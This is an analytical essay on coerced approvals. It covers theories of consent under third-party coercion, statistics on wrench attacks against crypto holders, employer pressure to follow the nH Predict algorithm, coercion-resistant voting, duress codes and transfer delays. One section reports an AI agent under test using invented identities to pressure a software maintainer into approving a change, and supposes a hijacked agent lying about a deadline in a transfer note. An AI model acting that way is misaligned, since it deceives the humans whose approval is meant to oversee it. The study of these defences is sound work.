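But having no acceptable alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. In an example from the same article, a rich patient has no acceptable alternative to an unpleasant drug that will save her life, yet she can surely consent to it. It also doesn't seem to matter whether injustice caused the predicament. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could permissibly amputate the limbs of patients who agreed, even where unsafe building had contributed to the injuries.

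The lender may be exploiting the borrower, but the borrower's consent to the loan seems valid as long as the lender didn't create his predicament. David Zimmerman shows why the cause matters with an example in which an employer offers a castaway a miserable wage that she needs to survive. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive if the employer is also preventing anyone from building a boat. The offer should be compared with the life she could have had if the employer had left her alone.

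### Rational choices that waive nothing

An old objection is that threats don't invalidate consent at all. The controller consciously compared two outcomes, chose the better one, and would probably defend her choice afterwards. Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and Aquinas thought that acting out of fear of violence was still voluntary.

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, accepts that a person who gives in to a threat still makes her own choice. People can be proud of how they responded to a threat, which would make no sense if the response were not their own. He explains that consent always involves a contrast. A person consents to making a payment rather than to some alternative, although people often leave the alternative unstated.

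The controller consented to paying rather than letting the man hurt her daughter. Enoch tests whether her consent is valid toward a particular person by asking which alternative she was entitled to from that person. She was entitled to have the man leave her daughter alone whether or not she made the transfer. Her consent is therefore valid toward him only if she consented to paying rather than keeping the money with her daughter safe, and she did not.

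Millum gives her less credit as a decision-maker. On this view, the man left her only one reasonable option, so he in effect made the decision, which he had no authority to make. She therefore acted reasonably without exercising her own right to decide. Enoch thinks the controller's justified pride in her decision is enough to refute this.

Dougherty's explanation does not depend on who was in control. Suppose the man says he may take the money because she approved the transfer. She can reply that she approved it only because he threatened her daughter, which he had no right to do. He wronged her to get her approval, so he can't use it to answer her complaint about the money. Her reply is just as good even if she was calm and rational when she approved.

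I think the objection fails. A rational choice shows which of the available options was best for her, but it doesn't give someone who wrongfully took away a better option the right to benefit from her choice.

### The puzzle of third-party coercion

In the cases so far, the person who made the threat was also the one trying to rely on the consent. At a checkpoint, these are usually different people. If the man owns the account that receives the 2.4 million dollars, the approval is clearly invalid toward him. But the bank, which threatened nobody, also relied on the approval when it moved the money.

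Enoch explains why this is puzzling with the example of a man who hires a bodyguard because somebody has threatened to beat him up. He would not have hired her without the threat, yet he plainly owes her the fee. So a wrongful threat doesn't always invalidate the consent it produces. Franklin Miller and Wertheimer similarly argued in 2010 that a person under threat can give valid consent to someone who had no part in the threat, even if the recipient of the consent knows about it.

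Millum replies with a case in which a coercer threatens to beat a woman up unless she gives 500 dollars to a third person, who innocently accepts the money and puts it in his mattress. Once she has escaped the coercer, she asks for it back. He should clearly return it, and Millum thinks this is because her consent to the transfer was never valid. If the coercer took over her decision, it makes no difference who received the money.

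The recipient may sometimes act even when coercion makes the consent invalid. In another of Millum's cases, a coercer will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattoo artist can't stop him, and she asks the artist to go ahead because she would rather have the tattoo than the beating. Millum thinks her consent is invalid but that the artist may tattoo her anyway. A recipient who knows about the threat may proceed if that would be a reasonable joint decision, one that the recipient and the coerced person would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. If the recipient has an easy alternative that the coerced person would prefer, the recipient must not proceed.

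Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, finds this unstable. Tattooing someone without wronging her normally requires her valid consent. The artist doesn't wrong the woman, since she has no reason to resent him or demand an apology. It follows that her consent was valid, which contradicts the principle that coercion always invalidates consent. Kiener keeps the first principle and limits the second. Coercion invalidates consent only if the recipient does one of the following:

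- He makes the threat himself or helps the person who makes it.
- He exploits the threat to get something extra, for instance by charging five times the usual price for the tattoo.
- He refuses the victim an easy way out, for instance when a telephone call from him would make the coercer give up.

Kiener also objects to making validity depend on a joint decision. Suppose someone will kill the artist if he does the tattoo, and the woman manipulates him into doing it. The joint decision is terrible because it ignores his interests, but he hasn't wronged her by doing the tattoo.

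Several others also look at the recipient's conduct. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the recipient gives the victim every option he has a duty to give her and none that he has a duty to withhold. Enoch reaches a similar result by comparing what the victim chose with the relevant alternative. The threatened man has no right to have the bodyguard prevent the threat from being made, so the relevant alternative is facing his attacker unprotected, and he did choose to hire her over that.

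*Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) defends a middle position, that the recipient may act permissibly even though the consent is only partly valid. It argues that treating such consent as fully valid has troubling implications.

Kiener's and Enoch's accounts imply that the controller's approval is valid toward a bank that couldn't have known about the man, while Millum's implies that it is invalid. Dougherty's answer is more complicated, because he thinks it matters what the victim really wants the recipient to do.

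In one of Dougherty's examples, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She sincerely asks the bystander to smash the teapot, because otherwise she will lose the vase. Dougherty thinks the bystander has her valid consent. In another example, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her, but he doesn't care whether the stranger does it. She asks, hoping the stranger will refuse. Her request is insincere, so it does not make the pinch permissible.

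The same distinction applies to the man outside the school. If he will leave only once the money arrives, the controller wants the bank to pay. If he is only listening for her to press the button, she would much prefer the bank to refuse, though the signed record is the same in both cases.

The wire transfer also differs from all these examples because the controller is giving up the company's property, whereas the woman with the teapot, for instance, is giving up her own. Dougherty considers a man who kicks an innocent woman because a gunman will otherwise shoot him. The kick is justified, but she still has a complaint, and he should compensate her if he can, because he may not leave her to bear the burden of his escape.

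The company could say something similar. It authorized the controller to approve payments for its business, not to pay a ransom for her daughter, however understandable her decision was. If that is right, her approval might not waive the company's claim, even on theories that treat the victim's own consent as valid. It doesn't follow that she owes the company 2.4 million dollars, which would be harsh, since the man should pay.

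### Permission, blame and loss

Much of the disagreement about the bank matters less once we separate three questions: whether it was allowed to pay, whether anyone can blame it for paying, and who should bear the loss.

A bank with two good signatures and no reason for suspicion can rightly pay. Millum says someone who is innocently unaware that consent is invalid does nothing wrong by acting on it. Kiener would say the consent is valid, so the payment does not wrong the controller.

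The case is different if a bank employee learns about the threat before the money leaves. Suppose the bank could show the transfer as complete while holding the money back, at no risk to the child. The controller would prefer that, so Millum, Kiener and Enoch would all object if the bank simply paid. If the man would notice the trick, paying may be the best thing the bank can do for the controller, although the bank would also have to consider the company.

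Blame depends on what the bank knew and what it should have found out. If a researcher has reason to suspect that a husband is forcing his wife to join a study, Millum thinks the researcher must find out more. He warns that asking questions can put her in greater danger if her husband notices. A bank faces the same problem, because if an employee telephones the controller to check on her, the man threatening her may overhear.

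Someone can be blameless and still have to return money they received. Enoch and Millum disagree about whether the original consent was valid, but they agree that the innocent recipient should return the cash in his mattress. Enoch, who thinks the consent was valid, compares the recipient to someone who finds a stash of money, permissibly takes it, and later learns whose it was.

Neither has an easy answer if the money is gone. Millum considers a recipient who spent it before the victim asked for it back. The victim and the recipient then both have a complaint against the coercer, and Millum thinks that deciding how they should divide the cost takes further moral argument. The bank is in much the same position, because it has already sent the 2.4 million dollars on. If the man has disappeared with it, either the company or the bank must take a loss that neither deserves.

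How the loss is divided may also affect how often people make such threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coercers, unlike natural disasters, may respond to incentives. If companies forgive employees who give in to threats, giving in becomes more reasonable, and threatening them may become more profitable. If companies punish them, fewer may give in, but those who do will suffer for somebody else's crime. Cancelling the transfer would avoid this choice by depriving the coercer of his profit without punishing the controller, but only if the bank can still recover the money.

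## How are people forced or pressured into approving?

Criminals do make threats like the one against the controller's daughter, and the best records of them come from cryptocurrency thefts. Anyone who has a bitcoin holder's private key can sign a transfer of her money. Many holders keep the key themselves, often on a small device at home, so a transfer needs only one person's approval.

### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

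People in the industry call a physical attack on a cryptocurrency holder a "wrench attack", after an *XKCD* webcomic in which two characters discuss getting information out of someone with a five-dollar wrench instead of by hacking. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) found no definition in legislation or earlier research, so a criminal law expert on their team built one from English and French law. They define a wrench attack as one that physically targets owners of cryptocurrency to take it unlawfully, by force or by the threat of force or harm. The definition excludes attacks on equipment and thefts by insiders that don't target a person's own coins.

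The researchers then interviewed ten people, six of whom were victims or closely connected to one, and heard about eleven attacks. They also collected 146 news articles published between December 2014 and October 2023, which described 147 incidents, 105 of which met the definition. Finally, they searched online forums. They found no reports of wrench attacks in about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, and three accounts by victims in 45 million posts on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum.

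Burglary was the most common form of attack in the news reports, with 38 cases, followed by 24 kidnappings and 23 robberies. Six cases were mainly murders. In five incidents, corrupt police officers took victims to a police station and used fake reports and accusations to extort cryptocurrency from them. Attackers succeeded in 70 of the 105 cases and failed in 29, for example because the wallet was empty or the victim refused. The study found no sign that experience or security awareness protected people.

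Not all of these attacks produced a coerced approval. In 30 cases the attackers demanded a means of access, such as a password or the device itself. A thief who takes the device and its PIN can sign the transfer later without the owner approving anything. In 66 cases the attackers demanded the cryptocurrency, which the victim often has to send herself. The signature is valid whether the thief or the victim signs, as it was for the controller's wire transfer.

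Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, makes a similar point in *Physical attacks on crypto holders*, which is that an attacker can make the victim send the money instead of breaking the system. In March 2026, attackers broke into a couple's home in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, and used violence to make them transfer about 900,000 euros in bitcoin. CertiK (2026), a company that audits the security of blockchain projects, describes the case and found no report that anyone had recovered the money.

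A bank might have delayed such a payment or tried to recall it. Someone who holds her own key has no intermediary to do this, as The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) notes. Yavas and Brömme (2026) warn in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* that blockchain transactions are irreversible, so a successful attack can cause an immediate, unrecoverable loss.

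The network won't undo a transfer, but the victim may still get some of the money back. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia demanded 10 million USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, for a South Korean man. His family reportedly paid 3 million, and the authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it. In two of the cases Ordekian and colleagues collected, an exchange held the coerced transfer for 24 hours, which gave the victims time to stop it.

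### Threats against somebody else

CertiK warns that criminals can coerce an approver without capturing them, by threatening a spouse, child, employee or friend, and that these people are often easier to find and have had less security training. It expects most holders to abandon their precautions if they believe a loved one is in immediate danger.

France has had several cases of this kind. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that an elite police unit had freed a mother and her child on 14 April, a day after their abduction. The AFP report *France charges 88 over crypto kidnappings* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) describes a string of kidnappings and extortion attempts against the families of wealthy people who deal in cryptocurrency. Kidnappers cut fingers off two of the men they seized in 2025.

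Hostages also weaken the protection of a second approver. If both approvers care about the same hostage, as two parents would about their child, one threat may be enough to coerce both.

### How many attacks are there?

The interviewed victims had reported only two of the eleven attacks to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners and invite another attack, and others feared further trouble from the same offenders. Several doubted that the police would take them seriously. One man who did report being held at gunpoint in public said the authorities ignored the case from the start.

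Recruitment for the study shows how reluctant victims are to speak. Every victim had signed up as an expert and disclosed the attack only during the interview. The share of two in eleven comes from only ten participants, so it can't tell us how often victims in general report attacks, but it suggests that police and press records miss many of them.

CertiK counts only incidents that are public and that it can verify, for instance through court documents, reputable news reports or a victim's own testimony. It found 52 worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. French authorities count more widely. CertiK cites figures from the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, which are higher for France alone than CertiK's are for the whole world:

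| Count | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK, worldwide | 39 | 52 |
| CertiK, France only | 10 | 33 |
| French interior minister, France only | 45 | 77 |

Both French series show an increase in attacks, but CertiK's count more than tripled while the minister's rose by about 70%. Part of the increase in CertiK's figures may therefore come from better press coverage of French cases. CertiK also found that attacks worldwide fell by half between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 35 to 17. French police recorded 41 incidents in the first quarter. If the minister counted the same kinds of incident, that leaves 36 for the second, a small decline. CertiK lists reporting delays as a possible reason for the low numbers in May and June.

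France's national prosecutor for organized crime has published figures for a longer period. DL News' *French police record 135 crypto kidnapping cases since 2023* (2026) gives three cases for 2023, 18 for 2024 and 47 for 2026 up to late April, and Crowdfund Insider's *French Authorities Indict Offenders in Crypto Wrench Attacks and Targeted Kidnapping Ring* (2026) gives 67 for 2025. By late April 2026, prosecutors had charged 88 people in twelve of these cases. The interior ministry's annual cybercrime report, *Rapport annuel sur la cybercriminalité 2026*, also reports that kidnappings of people who work in the crypto industry increased in 2025, but gives no total.

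CertiK's count of home invasions rose from one to 20, but some of this rise may be due to classification. CertiK puts each incident in a single category based on the main form of coercion, so an abduction that begins in the victim's home could count as either a home invasion or a kidnapping. Attacks in the home are also not new, since burglary was already the most common type of attack in the news reports that Ordekian and colleagues studied.

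CertiK sells security assessments to executives who fear such attacks, and its report ends by advertising them, so it has a reason to make the danger look large. Its incident counts don't seem inflated, since the official French ones are higher, but its financial figures need more care because they include ransoms that nobody paid and money that the authorities froze. CertiK records an "exposure" of 124.1 million dollars for the first half of 2026, against 10.5 million a year earlier. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, separates actual losses from unsuccessful attempts. It estimated that victims lost about 30 million dollars in the same six months, or 107 million with unsuccessful attempts included, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026).

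The official counts can serve as a minimum for France, and they are good evidence of a rise since 2023. A bank can't use them to work out how likely a given approval is to be coerced, because it would also need to know how many approvals people give in total and how many coerced ones nobody reports. The estimate of one in 100,000 in the earlier example was an assumption, and none of these sources provides a measured figure to replace it.

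The counts also come from an unusual group, cryptocurrency holders. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that criminals target them partly because it is hard to force someone to make a large bank payment, whereas a cryptocurrency transfer has no upper limit. A company controller whose payments need a colleague's signature and pass through a bank is probably a less attractive target. She would become more attractive if her approval alone could release a large, irreversible payment.

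### Partners and relatives

The attackers in the news reports were mostly strangers. Friends, relatives, romantic partners and business associates took part in only eleven of the 105 incidents reported in the news, but in five of the eleven described in interviews. The interview sample is tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction, because a victim has more reasons to hide an attack by her husband than one by a gang, and a newspaper has less reason to report it.

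Ordekian and colleagues propose the term "cryptocurrency-facilitated domestic economic abuse" for cases in which a partner or family member takes over someone's cryptocurrency. One interview concerned a person who coerced or harmed an intimate partner to get their cryptocurrency. The news articles contained three more cases. In two, the victim had recently met the offender on a dating app, and in the third, a son stole from his father.

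The offenders in the three news cases drugged their victims, so the cases are poor examples of coerced approval. Someone too drugged to know what she is doing lacks the competence that valid consent requires, whether or not anyone has threatened her.

Threats without violence were also more common in the interviews, with six incidents of blackmail or verbal abuse, compared with three in the much larger set of news articles. Some blackmailers were former partners or friends who threatened to release old or intimate pictures. The researchers suspect that victims report such threats less often, or that the police take them less seriously.

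Unlike a burglar, a partner who lives with the approver may know her PIN, can be in the room whenever a request arrives, and can punish a refusal days later. CertiK's count and the French counts would probably leave out a woman who approves transfers for years because she fears what her husband will do if she refuses, since no single event would bring her to the attention of the police or the press. The evidence shows that this kind of abuse happens, but how common it is among approvers is unknown.

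### Pressure from an employer

An employer can pressure approvers without threatening anyone's safety, by penalizing disagreement with a machine. The best-known example is naviHealth, a company owned by the American health insurer UnitedHealth. It managed the care of older patients who were recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care each patient would need, and its employees followed the patients' progress.

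In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told these employees to keep patients' stays close to the algorithm's predictions. The 2022 target was to stay within 3% of the predicted days, and the company narrowed it to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool served as a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

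For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee who had to meet such a target for every patient could hardly ever disagree with the algorithm. If the target applied to the average across all her patients, she could keep one in care longer than predicted only by sending another home earlier than predicted.

This penalty depended on what the employee decided, unlike a demand for faster work. Under the account of coercion given earlier, that makes the pressure more likely to have undermined her approval, particularly if she could not afford to lose her job. The penalty also defeats the purpose of having her check the algorithm. Her records would show a trained professional agreeing with the prediction in case after case, just as they would if the predictions were excellent.

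That same month, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care, and that patients who appealed won more than nine times out of ten. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't give the algorithm's overall error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases.

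In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The company had told customers in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families could argue that it broke its promise by leaving those decisions to an algorithm. The judge did not decide whether it had.

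STAT's reporting is based on internal documents and employee accounts from one company. It is good evidence that the pressure existed there, but it doesn't establish how many decisions the employees would have made differently without it, or how many other employers set similar targets.

### Pressure from AI systems

An AI agent that needs a person's approval may try to influence that person. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that an agent under test had used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve a change. Maintainers decide which changes go into shared software, so the agent was trying to get through an approval checkpoint, but a human reviewer caught the attempt.

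An agent can invent identities to make its own request look like the wish of several people. A maintainer may give in because she wants to be helpful, or because she assumes the others have looked at the change. Her approval would then be obtained by deception, since it depends on a false belief about who is asking. It would also be coerced if the invented people made an illegitimate threat, such as threatening to publish her private messages unless she accepted the change.

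A single incident shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often agents do. Successful attempts are also harder to count than failed ones, because a maintainer who never discovers that the identities were invented won't report the attempt.

An agent that argues well enough might not need false identities. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

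Persuasion alone is not coercion, however effective it is. Unlike the man on the telephone, a persuader changes only what the donor thinks of her options, not the options themselves. If the persuader's reasons are true and she understands them, her consent may be better informed than before.

The persuader can still get an invalid approval by lying. A hijacked agent could falsely claim, in the short reason attached to a wire transfer, that the supplier will cancel a contract unless the money arrives today. If the controller believes this, she may feel just as much pressure as if the deadline were real.

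The study by Hackenburg and colleagues did not test approval checkpoints. A controller who reads one short note labeled as unverified is in a different position from a donor in a conversation, and she has a professional duty to be suspicious. But many agents can talk to their users at length, and a user who has spent an hour planning a purchase with an agent may have heard nobody else's view of it when the approval request appears.

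## Can a system detect or withstand coercion?

The bank can't tell from the controller's signature that her daughter has been threatened, because she would produce the same signature if she were approving freely. Cryptography can still help against coercion, as research on online voting shows. Cryptographers have designed elections in which a voter can do what a coercer demands in front of him and still cast her real vote for someone else. The election system doesn't detect the threat, but it is coercion-resistant, meaning that a coerced person can appear to comply without giving the coercer what he demanded.

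### How a voter can fool a coercer

A voter at a polling station marks her ballot alone in a booth, but at home her husband can stand behind her. Simple online voting systems give him more ways to coerce her, because she signs an encrypted ballot and posts it to a public list. He can hand her a ballot he has already encrypted and check that it appears on the list, or demand her signing key and test it against her public key.

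Earlier designs tried to make it impossible for a voter to prove how she voted. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, pointed out that this isn't enough. A coercer can still order her not to vote and check the list, make her submit a random ballot, or take her key and vote in her place. Their own design lets her lie about the key:

1. The election office checks the voter's identity and gives her a secret number, her credential, in a way that the coercer cannot observe. It publishes her name beside an encrypted copy of the credential.
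2. When the coercer demands her credential, she makes up a fake one. He can vote with it, or watch her do so, and the system accepts the ballot as usual.
3. At some other time, she votes with her real credential over an anonymous connection, so nobody can tell that she has voted. Her ballot contains her encrypted choice and her encrypted credential.
4. After the election, several authorities shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots so that nobody can trace them to voters. They then compare the encrypted credentials with the official list, using a test that reveals only whether two encrypted numbers are equal.
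5. They drop every ballot whose credential is not on the list and count the rest.

The coercer can see how many ballots had invalid credentials, but not who cast them. Anyone can add a few more invalid ballots to hide the real number.

Juels and colleagues define coercion resistance with a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter resists, by handing over a fake key and casting her own vote, or submits, by handing over her real key and not voting. The coercer has to guess which she did. His advantage is

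|P(right guess in the real election) − P(right guess in an ideal election)|,

where the ideal election shows him only the final totals. The system is coercion-resistant if this advantage is negligible, which roughly means that longer keys can make it as small as anyone likes.

The definition compares a system with an ideal election because no system can hide what the result reveals. If the coercer knows that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote shows him how the woman he threatened voted. She is safe only if he is unsure how other people will vote.

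The design also assumes that the coercer doesn't watch the voter all the time. The work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so Juels and colleagues considered the design practical only for small elections.

### Trying it on real people

A voter needs to know that the election office gave her a real credential, but she must not be able to prove it to anyone else. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for an online voting system called Votegral. The voter registers in person, in a privacy booth with a printing kiosk and a pile of envelopes, each with a different random number.

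To make a real credential, the kiosk first prints a code that commits it to certain values. The voter then picks an envelope and scans it, and the kiosk prints an answer that depends on both the code and the envelope. The kiosk couldn't predict which envelope she would pick, so it couldn't have given a correct answer for a fake credential. To make a fake, the voter scans the envelope first, which lets the kiosk work backwards and print a false proof that passes the same checks.

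The finished papers look alike. Only the voter saw the order in which the kiosk printed them, and she marks the envelopes with a pen to remember which is which. She can therefore tell real from fake by memory, but a coercer can't do so by inspecting any record.

In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), Merino, Azhir and colleagues tested this process on 150 people in a Boston park. They told 120 participants about fake credentials, and 96% of those understood what the fakes were for. Of the 92 people who chose to make at least one fake, 83 voted with their real credential when asked to. One of the other nine had thrown the real credential away. The remaining eight had marked theirs clearly, and the researchers couldn't explain the mistake, although they suggest that some people may have treated the researcher as the coercer. Overall, 83% of the 150 participants created and used their credentials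 correctly without help.

This is encouraging for such an unfamiliar procedure, but an error rate of one in ten is high for an election. The system can't warn a voter who uses the wrong credential by mistake, because the same warning would appear in front of a coercer. The participants voted within minutes of registering, and nobody threatened them, so the study doesn't show whether people would remember their markings a year later or stay calm enough to lie.

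Twenty-six percent of the participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced voter coercion or vote buying, and they most often named family members as the source. This counts against Estonia's simpler method, which lets a voter replace a coerced vote by voting again later. A husband, for example, can make his wife vote just before the deadline or keep her identity card until the election is over.

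### What makes the deception work

Fake credentials work only under certain conditions, which also apply to other secret signals.

The voter and the system need to agree on a secret in private before the coercion, or the coercer will learn it too. This privacy has to be compulsory, because the coercer could order the voter to skip an optional privacy booth or to film herself inside it. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, therefore proposes that in-person events for issuing voting tokens include a moment of "enforced physical security and privacy".

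She also needs the system's responses to the real and fake credentials to look the same to the coercer. If the fake credential produced an error message, he would demand another credential.

Finally, the outcome must stay hidden from the coercer for as long as he can still hurt the person he coerced. Elections do this well because they publish totals, which hide each person's vote among thousands of others.

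A wire transfer can provide the private moment and the matching responses. The controller could choose a second PIN when the company registers her key, and her screen could display "approved" whichever PIN she enters. But the outcome is hard to hide, because the man outside the school can check whether the 2.4 million dollars has reached the particular account he wants it in. If the bank secretly holds the money back, he can find out while he is still near her daughter. With bitcoin, he wouldn't need access to the account, because anyone can look up a transfer on the public ledger.

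The deception could still work if such transfers normally took until the next day and he could not keep up the threat that long, or if he only listened for her to press the button.

An alarm is easier to hide than a missing payment. If the second PIN makes the bank send the money and call the police, the man sees the payment he expects. The company may lose the money, but the controller has told someone that her daughter is in danger.

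### Duress codes

The controller's second PIN would be a duress code. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner (2008) analyse the usual version, in which a user has one normal code and one duress code. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, can see what the user types, and can make the user log in more than once.

Whether two codes are enough depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a burglar forces an employee to switch off an office alarm, and the duress code does so but also alerts the police. If he makes her enter both codes, one of them will alert the police. But suppose a robber takes someone to a cash machine that pays out marked notes in response to the duress code. He can make the victim withdraw money twice, using a different code each time. One bundle will be unmarked, and he can work out which later.

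Clark and Hengartner propose that if someone enters two different codes within a short time, the account should lock for longer than a robber can risk staying. The lock must not depend on which code the victim enters first. If only the duress code, which signals coercion, triggered the lock, the robber would know that she had used it. He can still make her write down both codes and then pick one himself at random, which gives him the normal code half the time. Adding more duress codes lowers his chances.

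Temporarily locking an account does little to protect a woman from a husband or an employer, who can wait for the lock to end or trigger it repeatedly to keep her out. She also needs a practically endless supply of duress codes if he can keep asking for another one. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words acting as a duress code. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10²² combinations. They expect many typing errors to produce non-words, which the system would reject without raising an alarm, but they did not test this with users.

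The bank must also protect the password-reset procedure, or a coercer will use that instead. For serious cases, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and resetting codes somewhere private, such as a bank branch.

### Emergency PINs and false alarms

In 2009, the US Congress asked for a study of emergency PINs for cash machines. In one proposed system, a customer whose PIN is 1234 would call the police by entering 4321. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used such a system, so there were no results to study.

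Banks told the Commission that frightened customers would struggle to reverse a PIN of up to twelve digits, and that a robber who saw a customer hesitate might think she was stalling and hurt her. Illinois officials had argued that resisting was unwise when machines usually limited withdrawals to about $200. The Commission also cited research suggesting that most robbers wait until the customer has withdrawn her money, when it is too late to enter a code.

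According to Police Magazine, Joseph Zingher, who patented one of these systems, compared the banks' argument to saying that if a technology can't save everyone, it should save no one. He has a point, because the banks had no evidence from real use either. The Commission said that its evidence was too anecdotal for a definite conclusion. Such codes also seem to be in demand. In a survey of 281 people, *The Password You Hope You Never Use* found that users considered banking a good use for duress passwords.

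A few ATMs did have alarm buttons, which offer some evidence about false alarms. Consumerist's *Mugging Alarms On ATMs Are Expensive And Useless* (2010) reports that in one trial from the Commission's study, a machine with an alarm generated 500 false calls to the police and no genuine ones. People can press a button out of curiosity, so a secret code should cause fewer false alarms. But users might still confuse their two codes, and robberies are so rare that even occasional mistakes could outnumber them. Police may respond more slowly after hundreds of false calls.

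For the controller, a false alarm might send armed police to a school, and a real alarm could also be dangerous if the man sees the police coming.

### Decoys and deniable encryption

Deniable encryption uses a similar trick to protect stored files. The normal password opens the real files, while a duress password opens harmless ones, and an observer can't tell from the encrypted disk whether it holds anything else.

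Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022) argue in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* that when an American court orders a suspect to unlock such a disk, the government may demand only a result it can verify. This leaves the suspect free to enter either password. But if investigators already know the names of some of the files, they can require that those files appear.

A criminal can make the same kind of check. Some bitcoin holders keep a small decoy wallet to hand over in a robbery. The decoy may satisfy a burglar who chose the house at random, but not a kidnapper who knows the victim recently sold a company for ten million dollars.

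A decoy also doesn't help when the coercer wants an action rather than a secret. The man outside the school already knows what he wants the controller to approve. Juels and colleagues note that deniable encryption doesn't solve coercion in voting either, because a coercer can dictate in advance the values the voter must use, so she can't lie about them afterwards.

Decoys and duress codes also endanger people who comply. If a kidnapper knows that hidden wallets exist, a victim who has handed over everything can't prove that nothing is left, and he may keep hurting her. The system deliberately prevents her from proving that she obeyed, because a coercer could otherwise demand the proof. In an election, this discourages vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. A violent criminal who can't check whether his victim obeyed may give up or become more violent.

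### Reading stress from the body

A system could try to measure the approver's fear instead of relying on her to send a signal. In *Chill-Pass*, Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) built a prototype that plays a user one minute of music that gives her pleasurable chills, while a headset records her brain waves and a watch records her heart rate. The prototype lets her in if her response matches the one she registered. The researchers expected the stress of coercion to distort the response, so that the system would refuse a frightened user.

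Wolotsky and colleagues tested the prototype on five students. It accepted all five genuine attempts and rejected 73 of 80 attempts by the wrong person, which gives the reported accuracy of 91.76%. This figure measures how well the system tells people apart. They never tested it on anyone under coercion because they considered it unethical to threaten their subjects. They relied on earlier research about stress instead, so their claim that the system resists coercion remains a hypothesis.

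Because coercion is probably rare, even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of coerced approvers and only 1% of free ones, and that one approval in 100,000 is coerced. A flagged approver is then about 90 times as likely as the average approver to be coerced, but only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. The others come from people who are ill, late or worried about something else. A commenter in *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"*, an online forum discussion, imagined a cash machine that failed only when its owner was in a hurry and really needed the money.

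A system that detects fear must also respond to it. If it refuses the payment, the coercer sees the refusal and may blame the victim, who can't simply choose to calm down. A silent alarm would be safer for her, but it would send the police the thousand false flags too. The method may also miss a wife who has lived with her husband's threats for years and feels no unusual stress when she approves another transfer.

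### Making coercion less profitable

Other defences need no secret. They limit what a coercer can get from one person in the time he has, and they work better if he knows about them in advance.

Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced for iPhones in 2024, delays changes to the account password when the phone is away from places its owner often visits. The change requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and then another scan. A thief who has watched the owner type her passcode can't take over the account with the passcode alone, and one who forces her to scan her face has to hold her for an hour for the second scan. By default the delay doesn't apply at home, where many attacks on cryptocurrency holders take place, but the owner can set it to apply everywhere.

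A delay protects the approver only if she can't remove it. If the controller can skip the wait by entering a code, the man will demand the code. The delay should also apply to every transfer of the same kind, because a delay that began only when the bank suspected coercion would reveal that suspicion to the man. Clark and Hengartner's lock must not depend on which code the user enters for the same reason.

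Spending limits reduce what a coercer can gain from one approval. A robber at a cash machine gets about 200 dollars, too little to make a kidnapping worthwhile. But limits can also prolong an attack. The Federal Trade Commission describes "express kidnappings", in which criminals drive a victim from one machine to another. A limit should therefore cover all of a person's accounts together, and a request to raise it shouldn't take effect the same day.

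A second approver in another city is harder to coerce than one at the next desk, because the man needs an accomplice or a threat that works on both people. The second approver can also refuse without being in the same danger, although the man may retaliate against the controller's daughter. A company could reduce this risk by letting any three of five approvers release a transfer by secret ballot, as in an election. The man then couldn't tell from a failed transfer whether the controller had voted against it. But the company would lose its record of who approved what, which is a large part of why it collects signatures.

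Reversal lets the controller do exactly what the man says, then ask the bank to cancel the payment once her daughter is safe. It works only until he moves the money somewhere the bank can't reach. Criminals who understand this will demand cryptocurrency, or spread the money across many accounts within minutes. A hold before the payment leaves is more reliable. In two of the attacks on cryptocurrency holders described earlier, a 24-hour hold gave the victims time to stop the transfer.

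### What an hour's delay might achieve

Suppose a bank holds every transfer for an hour before sending it. The following assumptions give a rough idea of the benefits and costs:

- One approval in 100,000 is coerced.
- In half of these cases, the approver manages to send a secret alarm as she approves.
- The police arrive as quickly as they did for robberies in the 2006 American figures that the Federal Trade Commission cites. They came within five minutes in 26.4% of cases and within an hour in 80.8%.
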